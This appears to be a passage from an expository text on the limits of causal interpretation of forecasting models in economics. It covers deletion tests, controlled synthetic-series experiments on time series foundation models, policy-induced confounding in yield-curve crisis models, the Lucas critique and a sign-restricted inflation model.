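*Beyond Coefficients* (Kuskova, Zaytsev and Coppedge, 2026) applies a similar idea to neural networks. Its model forecasts 16 indicators of democracy in 139 countries, and each forecast is a sum of separate contributions from the indicators' past values. Researchers often rank the links in such a model by a "causal score", which measures how much a contribution varies over time. Kuskova and colleagues instead delete one contribution at a time and call the link "forecast-necessary" if forecasts for 2020 to 2024 become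 significantly worse.

The two measures gave conflicting results for forecasts of suffrage. The indicator for equal access had a causal score of 0.0065, but deleting it made no significant difference. Equal protection had a lower score, 0.0056, but deleting it made the forecasts significantly worse (p ≈ 0.000000015). So a larger causal score does not guarantee a larger effect on accuracy. Deleting equal protection raised the average squared error by only about 0.002 percent, though, so calling it "necessary" would overstate its importance. With so many country-years, a change too small to matter can still be statistically significant.

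Kuskova and colleagues also did not retrain the model after each deletion, so their test shows what this trained model depends on, while Granger's concerns whether the information is available anywhere else. Suppose a forecast is 0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ and the two inputs are identical. Deleting x₁ halves the forecast, so the link looks necessary. But retraining without x₁ would give x₂ a weight of 0.8, with no loss of accuracy.

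### Changing the series a model receives

Deleting or replacing single inputs can create series that no real process would produce. Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026), in *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, avoid this by changing the process that generates the series. They wrote six generators of artificial data and changed one property at a time, such as the slope or the wavelength. They kept the random noise the same, so any change in the forecast must come from that property. They gave 200 steps of each series to Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 and compared the forecast for the next 200 steps with the input.

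Both models reproduced wavelengths from 5 to 100 steps almost perfectly. Chronos-2 also continued gentle trends well, while TimesFM-2.5 made them too flat. TimesFM-2.5 had trouble with trends that reversed every 25 steps or more, and Chronos-2 with trends that reversed every 50 steps or more. But a 200-step series that reverses every 50 steps contains only about three reversals, and Jander and colleagues say they can't tell whether the long interval or the small number of examples caused the failure.

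Their most general conclusion, that both models overestimate persistence, is less well supported. One test used series in which each value was a fraction β of the previous one plus noise. When they re-estimated β from the forecasts, it was too high. But the best central forecast for such a series soon becomes almost flat. With β = 0.3 and a last value of 1, it runs 0.3, 0.09, 0.027. Over 200 steps, tiny, slow movements in the forecast can dominate the estimate of β and raise it, even if the forecast is close to the best possible. Comparing the forecasts with the best possible ones would be a fairer test.

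This kind of experiment gives good evidence about how a whole model responds to a pattern, without showing which components produce the response. It also helps someone choose a forecasting model, but it doesn't explain why a trend reverses in the real economy.

### When policy changes the indicator

The crisis model of Bluwstein and colleagues relies on the slope of the yield curve, which a central bank can change by buying or selling long-term bonds. Suppose that what really causes crises is investors' appetite for risk, u, which also flattens the curve:

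slope = policy − u

crisis risk = 5 + 3u (percent)

If policy was zero throughout the training data, the slope was always −u, and a model could learn the perfect forecast, 5 − 3 × slope. If u then rises to 1, the slope falls to −1, and both the forecast and the true risk are 8 percent. If the central bank then sells long-term bonds until the slope is back at 0, the forecast drops to 5 percent, but the true risk remains 8 percent.

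An interventional Shapley value would correctly attribute 3 points of the original forecast to the slope, and deleting the slope would make the forecasts worse. The slope would also Granger-cause crises if it moved before them. Each result is correct about prediction, but the policy still fails. García-García and colleagues give a more obvious example. A model may predict more crime where there are more police because cities send police to high-crime areas, but withdrawing the police would not reduce crime.

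It is an open question whether the real yield curve works like this. Bluwstein and colleagues suggest that a flat curve may squeeze banks' lending profits, in which case steepening it could help. They also suggest that it may reflect investors taking more risks in search of higher returns, in which case steepening it might do little. The Shapley values are consistent with both explanations.

An account of cause and effect that is correct under one policy may not hold under another. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now called the *Lucas critique*, in 1976. People base decisions on what they expect policymakers to do, so a change of policy can change the relationships that a model learned. Suppose a central bank has long tolerated inflation, and 90 percent of any excess over its target carries over to the next year, partly because firms expect it to and set their prices accordingly.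 A model trained on those years will forecast that an excess of 5 points falls to 4.5. If the bank then commits to bringing inflation down and firms believe it, perhaps only 20 percent carries over, and the excess falls to 1 point. The model was accurate under the old policy, but the 90 percent depended on that policy.

A policy claim therefore needs evidence from outside the forecasting model. Above all, economists need to find policy changes that were not responses to the economic outlook and measure what happened to the actual outcome afterwards. They look for such changes in surprise policy announcements, unexpected cuts in oil supply and, occasionally, randomized trials. To answer Lucas's objection, they also need a reason to think people will react to the new policy as they did to the old one, such as evidence from earlier policy changes or a tested theory of how people form expectations.

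In *Blockwise Boosted Inflation*, Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger (2025) build some economic theory into a forecasting model. They sorted more than 50 indicators of British inflation into blocks for demand, supply and long-run trends. Following theory, they let strong economic activity only raise the forecast in the demand blocks and only lower it in the supply blocks. They also added oil-supply and global-demand shocks that other economists had isolated. The model attributes the recent surge in inflation mainly to global supply problems. Without the sign restrictions, it missed the downward pull of weak demand in the 2008 crisis, so the economic interpretation depends heavily on the assumptions. They describe the model as predictive and not fully structural, and they found that the size of each block's contribution depended on which block they trained first.

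Policy can also distort the data economists would use to check such claims. Bluwstein and colleagues point out that some of their model's false alarms may have been correct warnings, in countries where the authorities acted in time to prevent a crisis. The data record those years as "no crisis", so a model trained on them would underestimate how dangerous the warning signs were.
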